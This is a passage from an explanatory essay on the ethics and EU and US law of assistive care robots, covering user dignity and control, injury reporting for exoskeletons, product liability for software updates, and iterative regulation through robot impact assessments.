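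On this account, a robot's effect on dignity depends largely on who controls it. A feeding arm that waits for the user's signal makes them more independent, while one that a nurse starts before leaving the room may make them feel like an object. Sparrow and Sparrow would object that control involves more than getting what one wants. Someone who tells a cleaner where to put a chair also has their wishes taken seriously by another person, which a robot can't offer. That matters when moving furniture, but it is probably little comfort to a man who is waiting for someone to bring him a urine bottle.

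It is harder to decide who should have control when a person's choices are dangerous. Johnston (2022), in *Ethical Design and Use of Robotic Care of the Elderly*, describes a robot that stops an older person from climbing on a chair to reach a cupboard. This prevents a fall but compromises the person's choice and dignity. *Granny and the robots* describes a gentler approach in a flat that engineers adapted for a man with dementia. The system turned off the cooker if he left it on, but he could override this. If he went near the front door at night, the system played a recording of his daughter encouraging him to go back to bed, and it alerted staff only if he went out anyway. He slept better and was less often incontinent.

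Sharkey and Sharkey present the flat as a successful balance between safety and freedom. They do not mention that the man may have thought his daughter was really there. A rule against all deception would have prohibited the recording, and the door might have been locked instead.

Disability rights law mostly supports the case for independence. Bennett and colleagues point out that the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which also covers people with dementia, includes a right to live independently and take part in the community. The convention also obliges governments to promote affordable assistive technology, but Bennett and colleagues find it unclear whether such technology will broaden people's social lives.

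### What care workers want

Care workers are less enthusiastic than robot makers. Florek reports that 64.5% of workers in the large Finnish survey, which two trade unions supported, said that using robots was incompatible with their personal values. But a 2018 review found that workers did not generally feel threatened by robots and thought mainly about the benefits to patients. They liked robots that check vital signs, remind patients to take medicine or connect them with their families. They were most negative about robots doing physical tasks such as feeding and hygiene.

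The surveyed care workers' views conflict with the defence of the feeding arm, which is that eating without help matters a great deal to users. Users may see the arm as a better spoon, even if care workers see it as a robot doing their job. The surveys asked only workers, so they can't show what users would choose.

Florek's report for EPSU, the public service unions' federation, calls for robots that support care workers instead of replacing them. It recommends that developers involve care workers from the start, and that employers take residents' isolation and loss of privacy into account when they buy a robot. It also recommends that people oversee any care function that keeps someone alive. Unions want to protect jobs, but most of these measures would protect residents too.

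Sparrow and Sparrow propose putting the question to older people in a deliberative poll, in which a representative group hears from experts on both sides before voting. They insist that the poll include realistic alternatives, such as human care for fewer hours, because most people will choose a robot if the only other option is nobody. Sparrow and Sparrow expect older people to reject most care robots. That may be right for companion robots, but it seems less likely for robots that help someone get to the toilet in time.

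### Psychological stress in machinery law

Mahler explains that the EU's Machinery Regulation requires makers to consider the psychological stress people may feel when they encounter a robot, as well as the physical risks. Mahler's example is a robot whose height intimidates patients, children or older people.

The requirement appears alongside the risks of contact in the regulation's section on moving parts, so it suits a humanoid that comes up behind someone too quickly or a spoon that approaches the mouth too fast. It is much less clear that it covers a woman who is never afraid of her robot but can't sleep without it and becomes distressed when it goes away.

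Even for fear, makers have no agreed way to show that they have met the requirement. Ebers finds no established standards for how AI devices should communicate and interact with patients, or for the dangers to their mental health. Researchers could test for fear by having a robot approach volunteers at different speeds and heights, measuring their heart rates and asking them how they felt. But to test attachment, they would have to let people grow fond of a robot for months and then take it away, which an ethics committee might well refuse to allow. Records of what happens when robots break down or companies stop supporting them would be more practical evidence.

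The requirement also doesn't cover every robot. It should apply to the feeding arm, but not to the Paro seal as long as it remains classified as a toy, or to the NEO humanoid if it counts as a household appliance.

Other EU laws cover only small parts of the problem. The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerable people would catch only the more serious cases. Since August 2026, the Act has also required makers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. That rule would stop a company from passing off a robot's voice as a human caller's, but it would still let a robot tell a lonely man that it missed him if he knew it was a machine. EPSU wants the European Commission to propose duties on immaterial harm to vulnerable users, which the Commission itself suggested in 2020. China has already drafted rules on emotional dependence.

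### A robot that does a carer's job without a carer's duties

Ebers attributes the gap in protection to a split between two sets of rules. EU medical device law covers a product's physical hazards before sale, while national laws and professional ethics govern how doctors and nurses treat patients and protect patients' autonomy, dignity and trust. This split worked while people provided the treatment and used devices only as tools. But when a robot interacts with a patient directly, the quality of the treatment depends on the robot's program rather than the skill of a person using it. Ebers therefore argues that such robots should have to meet ethical and legal requirements similar to those for health professionals.

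A good care worker feeding a woman notices if she has trouble swallowing, asks whether she has had enough, and tells a nurse if she has stopped eating. A worker who forces food on her can lose their job, and a nurse who does so can lose the right to practise. The maker of a feeding arm, by contrast, must show that the arm is safe and works as promised. An arm that feeds everyone a little too fast for comfort may meet those requirements if nobody chokes, and no professional body can discipline it.

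The split leaves less of a gap in care homes than Ebers suggests, because a home keeps its duties when it buys a robot. In England, for example, care providers must treat the people they look after with dignity and respect. An inspector can ask why a resident eats alone with a robotic feeding arm. The provider may not be able to change the arm's software, but it can stop using the arm or have someone sit with the resident.

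A private home may have no care provider. If a son buys the same robotic arm for his mother and goes to work, the law on care services probably doesn't apply to anyone in the house. The maker is responsible for the product, but the son has no professional duties. Johnston discusses ethics committees as a way to oversee care robots in hospitals and care homes, but they would not cover her home either.

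It would also be difficult to turn a carer's duties into product rules. The EU has only limited powers over health care, which is mainly a matter for national governments. A laboratory could test some of the behaviour that respect involves, but not respect itself. In *Granny and the robots*, Sharkey and Sharkey suggest requiring a robot to ask permission before it touches or moves anyone. An assessor could check that a lifting robot asks, waits for an answer and stops if the person refuses. It would be much harder to write a requirement for noticing that someone has stopped eating because she is miserable, which for now requires a person.

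## Injury reports, evidence and compensation

Exoskeleton injuries are better documented in public records than injuries from any other assistive robot, because the FDA publishes the reports it receives about medical devices. The FDA's *TPLC* page for powered leg exoskeletons, which gathers the agency's records on that type of device, lists 17 reports from 2021 to 2025. Between six and nine of them involved a fracture. The exact number is unclear because one report can carry several fracture codes.

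An exoskeleton can break a bone without a fall. *Risk management and regulations for lower limb medical exoskeletons* (He, Eguren and colleagues, 2017) describes a user with a spinal cord injury who noticed swollen ankles and knees the evening after a supervised session and turned out to have fractures in both legs. The maker suggested several possible causes: osteoporosis, a muscle spasm that pushed the joints out of line, and ankle braces that restricted movement. Screening does not always prevent such fractures. A participant in *Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton in long-term manual wheelchair users* broke both heel bones after three sessions, although a physiotherapist had checked every participant beforehand.

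Recalls have been small, and makers do not always take the device back. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall ReWalk* (2021) reports that after two ReWalk battery packs caught fire while charging, the maker sent customers a letter about safe charging and storage. That recall covered 350 devices. RecallCheck's *ReWalk Personal 6.0* reports an earlier recall of 127 ReWalks after complaints of an injury to the lower leg. In 2025 the French company Wandercraft warned that its Atalante X could lose its balance sideways and let the patient fall. The problem affected three devices, and the company told operators to keep a hand on the frame throughout each session. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Atalante X* (2025) gives the cause as "use error", but an injured patient's lawyer would probably argue that a frame that can topple sideways is defective.

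Injuries from other assistive robots in homes and care homes are much harder to trace. Factory accidents are easier to find because the US workplace safety regulator publishes its investigations. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* covers one from 2019. There seems to be no similar public series for care home residents, so the lack of well-known cases is weak evidence that robots rarely hurt them.

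### Why these counts do not give an injury rate

The FDA cannot calculate an injury rate for a device because it knows neither the number of injuries nor the amount of use. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns that people under-report incidents, that reports contain errors and may give unverified causes, and that the agency lacks information on how often people use a device.

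If Americans owned 1,000 exoskeletons throughout those five years and all 17 reports described injuries, the rate would be 0.34 injuries per 100 devices per year. If people reported only one injury in ten, the true rate would be 3.4. If half the owners had also stopped using their devices, the rate for devices still in use would be 6.8. Reports rose from two in 2021 to six in 2025, but this could be only because more people had exoskeletons after Medicare began paying for them.

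Clinical trials do record how many people used the device. *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis*, a randomised trial, reported serious adverse events in 12 of the 78 people in the exoskeleton group and 14 of the 83 who had standard care. Only two fractures were related to the exoskeleton, and both may have existed before the trial. *Randomized, crossover clinical trial on the safety, feasibility, and usability* compared an exoskeleton with ordinary leg braces in 100 training sessions with each device. It recorded 17 adverse events with the exoskeleton and 31 with the braces, mostly skin damage and pain.

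These results are reassuring, but they come from supervised sessions with selected people. He and colleagues found that 20 of 28 registered exoskeleton trials excluded people because of their bone health, a criterion that would exclude many older women. Only 36 of the 87 studies in *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments* gave any information on adverse effects. In one study described in *Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury*, programming errors caused two people to fall a total of three times. An overhead tether, which few people have at home, caught them.

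Lifeward (2026), the maker of the ReWalk exoskeleton, reported leg fractures during ordinary use linked to 3% of the devices prescribed since 2013, a figure of 0.3% for 2020 to 2025, and no fractures among 97 German users since 2018. If each user had a 3% risk, a group of 97 would still have no fractures about one time in twenty, so the German result suggests that the risk is below 3% but can't show that it is close to zero. Lifeward also counts devices rather than hours of walking, so unused exoskeletons lower the reported fracture rate.

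### Who must report an accident

Suppose a transfer robot, which moves people between bed and wheelchair, drops a care home resident and she breaks her hip. In the EU, the duty to report this depends on what kind of product the robot is.

| The robot is | Who must report | To whom | What the public usually sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A medical device | The maker, if the device malfunctioned and may have contributed to the injury | The national medical device authority | Safety notices to customers, but not the incident report |
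| A consumer product | The maker, once it knows that the product caused a serious injury | National authorities, through an EU website | Alerts about dangerous products, but not the accident report |
| Only a machine for use at work | The maker, if it believes that the machine presents a risk; the employer, if the accident injures staff | Market surveillance or workplace authorities | Usually nothing about the individual accident |

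A transfer robot for disabled people is most likely a medical device, so its maker would have to report a serious fall. But the maker can report only the incidents it knows about, and often only the care home can tell it about them. The Medical Devices Regulation only asks governments to encourage users and health professionals to report serious incidents. Some countries go further; Germany, for example, requires professional users to report them.

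As the last row of the table shows, workplace law may require a report if a robot crushes a nurse's foot but may not require one if it drops a resident, because the resident isn't a worker. Care regulation fills this gap in some countries. In England, a care home must notify its inspector, the Care Quality Commission, of a serious injury to a resident. The home must also tell the resident or her representative truthfully what happened, apologise, and follow up in writing. The commission uses these notifications in its inspections but does not normally publish them individually.

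American rules make more injury information public when the robot is a medical device. A nursing home must report device-related deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, which must then report them to the FDA. Anyone can read edited versions of these reports in the FDA's database, but it has had large omissions. Kaiser Health News' *Hidden Harm* found that since 2016 at least 1.1 million incidents, involving about 100 kinds of device, had gone into an internal FDA repository instead.

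Families who own the device can report injuries but don't have to. If a household robot is not a medical device, its maker reports to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Federal law limits the commission's ability to name the company. Owners can post their own reports on SaferProducts.gov, a public government website.

### Who is liable for the resident's fall

Suppose also that the robot had installed a software update the night before, which changed how its arms share a load. Her claim would fall mainly under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces one from 1985. It makes companies liable for defective products even if they were not careless. Giansanti and Gulino wrote in 2021 that the old liability rules were hard to apply to robots. The new directive removes one major doubt by stating that software is a product.

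The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original cutoff was 9 December, which would have left products first sold that day under neither directive, but the EU corrected it in May 2026. A robot sold in November 2026 stays under the old law, even if it receives a faulty update in 2028. An injured person's lawyer could argue that the update is itself a product covered by the new law, but a court would have to decide that.

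| Possible defendant | Basis of the claim | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | The directive, without proof of fault | The robot was not defective, or the defect did not cause the fall |
| Software supplier | The directive, as the maker of a defective component | The fault lay in the robot's design or the robot maker's instructions |
| Importer or EU representative | The directive, if the maker is outside the EU | Much the same as the maker's |
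| Care home | National contract and negligence law | Its staff took reasonable care |
| Remote operator or their employer | Usually national negligence law | The operator took reasonable care |

The maker cannot avoid liability by showing that the robot was safe when it left the factory, because the directive removes that usual defence for defects in software or updates under the maker's control, and for failure to supply an update needed for safety. Updates that another company supplies with the maker's consent count as under the maker's control. If the software supplier is also liable, the resident can claim the full amount from either company. A small supplier's contract may stop the maker from recovering the money from it, but no contract can limit what either company owes the resident.

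The care home is not liable under the directive merely for using the robot. It could become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the robot without the maker's consent and then put it back into service. Otherwise, the injured person must show that the care home broke its contract or was careless, for example by failing to train the night staff. A nurse's carelessness does not reduce the maker's liability to the injured person, though the maker might later recover part of the money from the care home in a separate dispute.

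The directive applies less clearly to a remote operator. It covers digital services that a product needs for one of its functions, and remote control might count as one. If the robot let go because the connection dropped, that looks like a defect. If the operator pressed the wrong button, the injured person's claim would more likely depend on national negligence law, which often makes employers pay for their employees' mistakes.

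### What she has to prove

A claimant must prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider the needs of the people the product is for, so a maker that sells robots to lift frail people cannot defend a grip that is safe only for someone who can hold on. Following a voluntary standard is not a defence in itself, but the claimant cannot prove a defect just by showing that the maker later released a better update.

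The directive makes her task easier with several presumptions, all of which the maker can try to rebut:

- The court presumes a defect if the robot obviously malfunctioned in normal use, broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- If the robot was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
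- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

A robot that opens its arms halfway through a lift has obviously malfunctioned. A malfunction is harder to prove if the resident grabbed the bed rail and the robot responded by lowering her too fast. The maker would say the robot behaved as designed, and her expert witness would need to know what its sensors had detected.

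The maker also has a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states can exclude this defence in some circumstances. That knowledge includes anything that emerged while the maker still controlled the robot. A company that collects fall data from thousands of robots would struggle to argue that the defect was impossible to discover.

An injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was responsible. The right to compensation also normally ends ten years after the robot first reached the market, or 25 years if the injury took a long time to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten years, but machinery law does not count planned updates as substantial modifications. If a planned update makes an 11-year-old robot drop someone, the claim may therefore have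 expired before the accident, unless a court treats the update as a separate product.

### Getting hold of the robot's logs

Machinery law gives an injured person no right to see a robot's safety logs, but the directive partly fixes this. Once she sues and shows that her claim is plausible, the court must order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the maker to present the data in a form that she and her lawyer can understand.

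Makers have to keep data on a learning system's safety decisions for only a year, but an injured person has three years to sue. If the person or their family waits 14 months, the maker may have lawfully deleted the record. The presumption against a maker that withholds evidence would then be little help, because it applies only to evidence the maker still has.

Two other laws could help her get evidence before a lawsuit. Under data protection law, she can ask for a copy of her personal data, which should include any video of the fall. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products access to the data they generate. But the user here is the care home that owns or rents the robot, and the log might show that its own staff were at fault. The home should at least take the robot out of service and block further updates until someone has copied the logs,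 because the next update could overwrite the software the robot was running when it dropped her.

### Psychological injury

The directive covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health", which one of its recitals describes as harm that affects the victim's general state of health and could require therapy or treatment. If the resident develops post-traumatic stress and panics whenever anyone tries to lift her, she can claim for that as well as for her hip. National law determines whether she can also claim for pain and suffering.

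This does much less for someone who grieves when a companion robot is away for repair, because ordinary sadness is not a medical condition. Even with a diagnosis of depression, she would have to prove that the robot was defective, and it is hard to say what level of emotional safety people are entitled to expect from a robotic seal. Makers can most clearly be liable for psychological harm when it follows a frightening accident.

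### What national law still decides

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused harm done by an AI system. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

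The withdrawal hardly affects the resident's claim against the maker, since she doesn't have to prove negligence. It matters more if the robot worked properly and the care home or a remote operator was at fault. Those claims now depend on each country's rules on evidence. If someone falls while a nurse is moving them, for example, German courts can require the care provider to show that it was not at fault. In England, which the new directive does not cover, the resident would normally have to prove negligence.

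If an accident happens in a private home, there may be no care provider to sue, and the robot's maker may be a start-up that has gone bankrupt. An EU importer or software supplier could still be liable. If nobody can pay, the directive allows governments to compensate victims through a national fund, but does not require them to set one up.

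## Impact assessments and rules that learn from developers

Eduard Fosch-Villaronga, the Leiden legal scholar who co-wrote the 2021 classification of healthcare robots, wants a way to find gaps in the law before an injury leads to a compensation claim, which settles only one case. Developers would assess the risks of each new robot and record where the rules block its design or fail to cover a risk. Lawmakers would use those records to revise the rules.

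### Why general principles are too abstract

In the 2010s several European projects tried to set out how the law should treat robots. Most started from existing laws and broad values and worked down to particular machines. *Towards a Legal and Ethical Framework for Personal Care Robots*, a doctoral thesis (Fosch Villaronga, 2017), argues that this produces guidance too vague for personal care. RoboLaw, an EU-funded project, covered care robots as one of several types but did no field studies and said little about how care robots differ from one another. A 2012 green paper treated privacy in assistive robots as a special case of privacy on computers, the kind of analogy that lawyers are used to but engineers are not. Respect for autonomy, for example, is a sound principle for a feeding arm, but a designer can't work out from it how long the arm should wait before offering another spoonful.

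The green paper rejected the idea of starting from individual robots because this might overlook some legal issues, fragment the problem, hide what robots have in common, and take a lot of time. The thesis responds to each objection. It argues that concrete cases show how the technology works, and that dividing the problem makes it easier to see which laws apply. It also argues that nobody can tell what two robots have in common without studying both; a drone and a care robot, for instance, may threaten privacy in much the same way. Its reply about time is that users' protection should not suffer because the analysis is slow. This reply is the weakest, because people may already be using the robots while the analysis goes on.

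Fosch Villaronga's own method combines the two approaches by applying a fixed list of legal and ethical headings to one robot in one setting. It is modelled on the privacy impact assessment that data protection law requires. But a privacy assessment of an exoskeleton would not cover the risk of the frame breaking a bone, and a separate assessment for each kind of risk would be tedious and could still miss something. The thesis therefore proposes a single assessment for the whole robot. Fosch-Villaronga's 2019 book on healthcare robots and the law calls this a Robot Impact Assessment and has an appendix on how to conduct one.

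### Assessing the feeding arm

The thesis applies the assessment's four steps to a passenger carrier, an exoskeleton and a socially assistive robot, but they also work for the feeding arm.

1. **Explain the context.** Suppose a woman with multiple sclerosis eats in a care home's dining room. She can move her head but not her arms, she sometimes has trouble swallowing, and one care worker looks after her table and two others.
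2. **Describe the robot.** The arm is fixed to her wheelchair, finds her mouth with a camera, and takes commands from a switch beside her head.
3. **Identify risk scenarios.** The thesis uses eight headings, which the table below applies to her arm.
4. **Reduce the risks.** The developer changes the robot where possible and notes what a change to the robot cannot fix.

| Heading | What could go wrong | Possible response |
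|---|---|---|
| Safety | The next spoonful arrives before she has swallowed | The arm waits for her signal |
| Consumer robotics | The seller exaggerates which foods the arm can handle | The maker tests the foods and lists them |
| Liability | The makers of the arm and the wheelchair blame each other for an accident | The two firms agree on responsibilities, and the arm keeps a log |
| User rights | The camera films the other people at the table | The arm processes images itself and deletes them at once |
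| Autonomy | Staff choose the pace | She sets the pace and can stop the arm |
| Dignity | The arm spills soup on her in front of other residents | The maker tests the arm with users and real meals |
| Ethics | The home stops sending anyone to sit with her | The home plans company at meals |
| Justice | She can't afford the arm | An insurer or public fund pays |

The maker can deal with the problems in the first six rows mostly through design, testing and contracts. It has little power over the last two, which depend on the care home and on whoever pays for care. An assessment can record these problems, but it needs a reader outside the company who can act on them.

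*An iterative regulatory process for robot governance* (Drukarch, Calleja and Fosch-Villaronga, 2023) uses a feeding robot as an example of a machine that fits no existing category, since it may combine a robotic wheelchair, an industrial arm and a feeding function. The paper exaggerates the legal difficulty, because the combination is a medical device if the maker sells it to people who cannot use their arms. The harder problem is technical, since the standards for wheelchairs and industrial arms do not specify how much force the spoon can safely apply.

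The thesis describes three options for a developer whose robot conflicts with the law: change the robot, ask the regulator to change the law, or go ahead and risk breaking it. It suggests that most roboticists try first and ask for forgiveness later. Asking for a change in the law is hardly an option in practice, because a small company has no regular way to tell lawmakers what it has found.

### From one robot's assessment to a change in the law

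Fosch-Villaronga and Heldeweg (2018), in *"Regulation, I presume?" said the robot*, call this missing channel a "backstep mechanism" and propose a regulatory process that repeats with each new robot. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021), in *D2.4 Policy brief for standard and policy makers*, go through its stages, which would work like this for the feeding arm:

1. The developer begins an impact assessment, using the current law and any findings from earlier robots.
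2. The assessment shows where the law blocks the design or misses a risk. One finding might be that no standard limits the force of the spoon.
3. The developer decides whether and how to continue. The decision and the findings go into a shared repository, where the next developer can look them up.
4. If the findings suggest that the law should change, the authorities draft a proposal. They can do so on their own initiative or because somebody asks.
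5. The authorities assess what the proposal would do and add their report to the repository.
6. Lawmakers accept or reject the proposal. Any new law becomes the starting point for the next robot's assessment.

The EU already assesses proposed laws and evaluates existing ones, and companies already write privacy assessments. Only the repository that connects them is new. At present, a company uses its assessment to show that it has complied, then usually files it away.

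A repository would save developers from repeating each other's work, but any guesses in it would still need testing. If ten companies each guess at a safe force for the spoon, an eleventh can see those guesses, but somebody still has to run the experiment. The authorities would also have to decide how many reports justify a review, since a single complaint may only mean that one company dislikes a rule.

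### What LIAISON tried

LIAISON, a project at Leiden University, tested parts of this idea around 2021. It built on a website from COVR, an EU-funded project on robots that work close to people. A developer who selects a field and a type of robot on the site gets a list of laws and standards that may apply. LIAISON asked whether a compliance tool like this could also carry information from developers to the people who write the rules.

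The researchers chose three standards, covering personal care robots (ISO 13482), rehabilitation robots and agricultural machinery. They reviewed the literature, held three formal meetings with representatives of ISO and the European Commission, and sent surveys through two European robotics networks and social media. They also ran workshops at the European Robotics Forum in April 2021. They used a Google Sheets file as the shared repository.

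A survey reported by Drukarch and colleagues asked whether a link between robot development and rule-making was missing. Only 7% of respondents thought a working link existed. Another 7% saw a link only between developers and standards organisations, 28% saw none, and 59% saw one that was too complex, including 21% who said it also lacked openness. Drukarch and colleagues report 27 respondents, but the percentages fit 29 answers, so the 7% who saw a working link were probably two people.

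The other samples were just as small. Of 26 respondents, 45% said their robot did not fit the standard's category and 40% did not know whether it was a medical device. In a group of 15, everyone claimed to understand the difference between a standard and a law, but about a third were confused about it. People who answer a survey on robot regulation probably care about the subject more than most, so these figures show that the problems exist but not how common they are among developers.

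### The gaps in ISO 13482

Some developers found ISO 13482 easy to follow and useful as it was. Others wanted more concrete examples and clearer guidance on protective measures, control systems and testing. The project also identified more specific faults:

- The standard never defines "personal care". One respondent was working on exoskeletons that fitted its category of physical assistant robots and still didn't know whether to follow the Medical Devices Regulation.
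- A robot's wrong decisions must not cause "an unacceptable risk of harm", but the standard does not say what makes a risk acceptable.
- The missing requirements for groups such as older people should, workshop participants said, cover differences in body size, reaction time and understanding of the situation, and set different limit values.
- The standard concentrates on physical safety. Participants wanted standards to take in privacy, psychological effects and liability as well.

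These findings mix problems with the rules and problems with developers' knowledge of them. The undefined risk threshold is a fault in the standard that only the body that wrote it can fix. A developer who doesn't know whether an exoskeleton is a medical device may have found an unclear rule, or may just need legal advice. The COVR website did not help much, because it did not explain how standards relate to law or how EU regulations, which apply directly, differ from directives, which each country turns into national law.

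Specialists can misread the rules too. Fosch Villaronga and Golia (2019), in *Robots, standards and the law*, argue that Article 1(3) of the Medical Devices Regulation, on products with both medical and non-medical purposes, brings exoskeletons for daily living under medical-device law. But the article does not cover an exoskeleton that its maker sells only to hikers, even if a similar one is used to treat patients. If a repository accepted every reported gap without a legal check, lawmakers could change rules that already work.

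### Did any standard change?

There is no evidence that LIAISON changed a standard. An ISO representative told the researchers that cooperation could be valuable and that the working group intended to take account of children, older people and pregnant women. Drukarch and colleagues add that a 2020 revision made no change on this point, but the revision came before the surveys, so it is weak evidence about the project's influence.

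The 2024 draft of the new ISO 13482 drops the personal care category, which Fosch-Villaronga had criticised as confusing since 2016. In *Science for Robot Policy*, Fosch-Villaronga, Shaffique and colleagues (2025) connect this change with the category's problems but do not credit LIAISON with it. BSI gives other reasons for the revision.

LIAISON tested only the first half of the process. It collected problems, passed them on and asked people whether they liked the idea. No authority is known to have used the spreadsheet to draft a proposal and assess its effects. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues describe the project as validating the idea that developers can supply useful knowledge for policy. That is fair, but the project did not show whether this knowledge leads to better rules.

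A follow-up project called PROPELLING dealt with the shortage of experiments by testing exoskeletons against ISO 13482. Its researchers measured physical signs of stress in users and concluded that the standard should treat fear of falling as a hazard. They also found that a sudden protective stop on stairs or a slope can throw the wearer off balance. They recommended changes to the standard, including more guidance on users with different bodies, and the work won an EU Product Safety Award. These results are more useful to a standards committee than survey results because they identify a hazard and a way to test for it.

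The Leiden group has since expanded the process into a five-step model that goes from laboratory simulations to trials in homes and then to advice for policymakers. The group plans to judge the model partly by asking stakeholders whether the results are useful, counting publications and citations, and checking whether other researchers can repeat the method. The model could do well on all of these measures without changing any law. A better test would be to count how many recommendations the authorities adopted, and then check whether injuries or complaints fell.

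### Private standards and public choices

Fosch Villaronga and Golia worry about who makes the choices in a standard. Laws protect a wide range of interests, including privacy and dignity, but are often too abstract for an engineer to apply. Standards are more specific and can be applied, but they mostly reflect the interests and knowledge of industry. Decisions by a committee or manufacturer about what counts as an acceptable risk for a frail person arguably belong to a public authority.

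The EU Court of Justice held in *James Elliott* (2016) that harmonised standards form part of EU law, but standards bodies charge for copies. Fosch Villaronga and Golia see this as a sign that law is becoming private. The court partly addressed that complaint in 2024, when it ruled that the Commission should not have refused two non-profit groups free access to four harmonised standards, three of them on toys.

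Public lawmakers do not always do better. The robot company Starship helped draft Virginia's 2017 law on delivery robots, which gave the robots "all the rights and duties of a pedestrian" on pavements and crossings. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics cited Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

It would make sense for engineers to measure the force at which a robot's spoon bruises an older person's gums, and for a public body that has heard from users to decide how many of them may suffer a bruise in exchange for a cheaper robot arm. EU law already allows some of this, because the Commission requests harmonised standards and can restrict one that falls short. But the Commission can't judge a choice that the standard never states, such as how much risk counts as "acceptable".

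Fosch Villaronga and Golia suggest putting outside pressure on the standards bodies. Courts could accept compliance with a standard as good practice only if the people it affects had helped write it or if it respected fundamental rights. Governments could also publish lists of companies that follow no standard or code of conduct. The first idea would give committees a reason to invite patients. The second could backfire, since a company could get off the list by adopting the weakest code available.

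### Objections to the iterative process

**Industry could capture the process.** Developers would write most of the assessments, and they have a much stronger reason to report a rule that delays a sale than a risk that no rule covers. For example, the maker of a feeding arm will quickly notice a test it considers pointless, but it gains nothing by reporting that users now eat alone.

Drukarch and colleagues reply that patient organisations and consumer groups should take part early, and that standards bodies should seek them out. That would help, but LIAISON itself recruited largely through robotics networks. Care providers could also file their own assessments. *READY?*, a digital questionnaire with a workshop for organisations considering care robots, covers care, privacy, ethics, technology, costs and how the robot would fit into the institution. Four care facilities and services have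 tried it. If care providers' answers went into the same repository as the makers' reports, lawmakers would learn about cases like the resident who eats alone.

**The rules might keep changing.** A company that spends three years designing a robotic arm needs to know which requirements will apply when the arm is finished. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and nine of the 15 people LIAISON asked did not think this was too long. Workshop participants added that frequent changes could make standards less dependable, that a committee should not react to single cases, and that some fields have too few experts for faster reviews. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues would put new findings into guidelines and standards first, because these are easier to change than laws. This is a convincing reply to the concern, and at the moment delay is a bigger danger than frequent change. ISO 13482, for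 instance, was still awaiting its replacement after 12 years.

**Small firms would pay the most per robot.** A large company can spread the cost of an assessment over thousands of robots, while a start-up might sell only 50. Fosch Villaronga and Golia accept that a repository would take a lot of time and money at first, but expect online tools and automation to make it cheaper. Small firms might also gain the most from other companies' findings, since Drukarch and colleagues report that young companies often lack legal knowledge. Whether they gain overall depends on how much the new assessment repeats work they already do. The feeding arm's maker already has to write a risk analysis for medical-device law and may need a privacy assessment too. One document that served all three purposes would add little work, but a third separate file would be hard to justify for an arm that few people buy.

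**Companies may hide their failures.** Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues acknowledge that firms fear lawsuits, damage to their reputation and the loss of investors. They warn that without compulsory reporting and protection for those who report, the records will leave out many incidents. The EU's new liability rules could make companies more cautious about recording failures, because a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. For example, a record that a robot arm sometimes misjudges when the user has swallowed would help other developers, but someone who choked could also use it in a lawsuit against the company.

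EU aviation law offers a possible answer. It requires airlines and their staff to report certain safety incidents and restricts the use of those reports to assign blame. A similar rule for robots could protect the report that a company sends to the repository while leaving the robot's own logs open to the courts. The woman in the dining room could still prove what the arm did, and other makers could learn about the fault before it occurred in their own arms.

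## Whether assistive robots need a law of their own

A shared record of developers' findings would improve the existing laws piece by piece. Some lawyers and politicians would rather write a new law for robots, or at least set up a public body for them. Mahler cites a 2023 article in which Riccardo Vecellio Segate and Angela Daly call for a full EU regulation on smart robots that work alongside people. Applied to assistive robots, the argument runs roughly as follows:

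1. Assistive robots combine bodily contact, data collection and social influence.
2. Existing laws divide these risks according to the product's label.
3. Amending each law separately would leave the combination uncovered.
4. Assistive robots therefore need a single legal framework.

### Contact, data and influence in the four robots

| Robot | Bodily contact | Data collection | Social influence |
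|---|---|---|---|
| Exoskeleton | Constant | Movement data | Little |
| Feeding arm | At every mouthful | Video, if it has a camera | Little |
| Paro | Stroking and holding | Very little | Strong |
| NEO | Occasional, unless a frail owner leans on it | Video, sound and maps | Some, through conversation |

Only NEO, the home humanoid, clearly combines all three, so the argument fits where assistive robots are heading more than the robots care homes use today. The trend does seem real, though, because a company that adds a conversational AI model to a lifting robot also adds microphones and a persuasive voice.

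A modern car also records its driver, talks and can kill people. This combination is therefore not unique to robots, which could count against giving them their own law. But the EU has detailed laws just for approving cars, so the comparison supports a law for robots at least as well as it undermines one. Those laws leave the driver's privacy mostly to the GDPR, so a product can evidently have its own safety law without that law covering everything.

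Existing law only partly divides the risks by label. The GDPR binds 1X, NEO's maker, whether the robot is classed as a machine or a household appliance, and the new Product Liability Directive covers all four robots. Labels matter mostly for safety checks before sale, cybersecurity duties and accident reporting. A new law would add most in those areas and much less on privacy or compensation.

### Is there a risk that only a single law would cover?

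The hardest claim to prove is that amending each law separately would miss problems that arise only in combination. Its defenders need to name a harm that can happen even when every separate law works properly.

Suppose a lifting robot talks to a woman with dementia every morning, and she keeps still during the lift because she trusts its voice. Her daughter worries that she is too attached to the robot and switches off its friendly manner. The next day the robot gives its instructions in a flat voice, and the woman stiffens, grabs the bed rail and falls. The robot had passed its lifting test with a dummy, and the switch worked as designed, but nobody had tested a lift with the friendly manner switched off.

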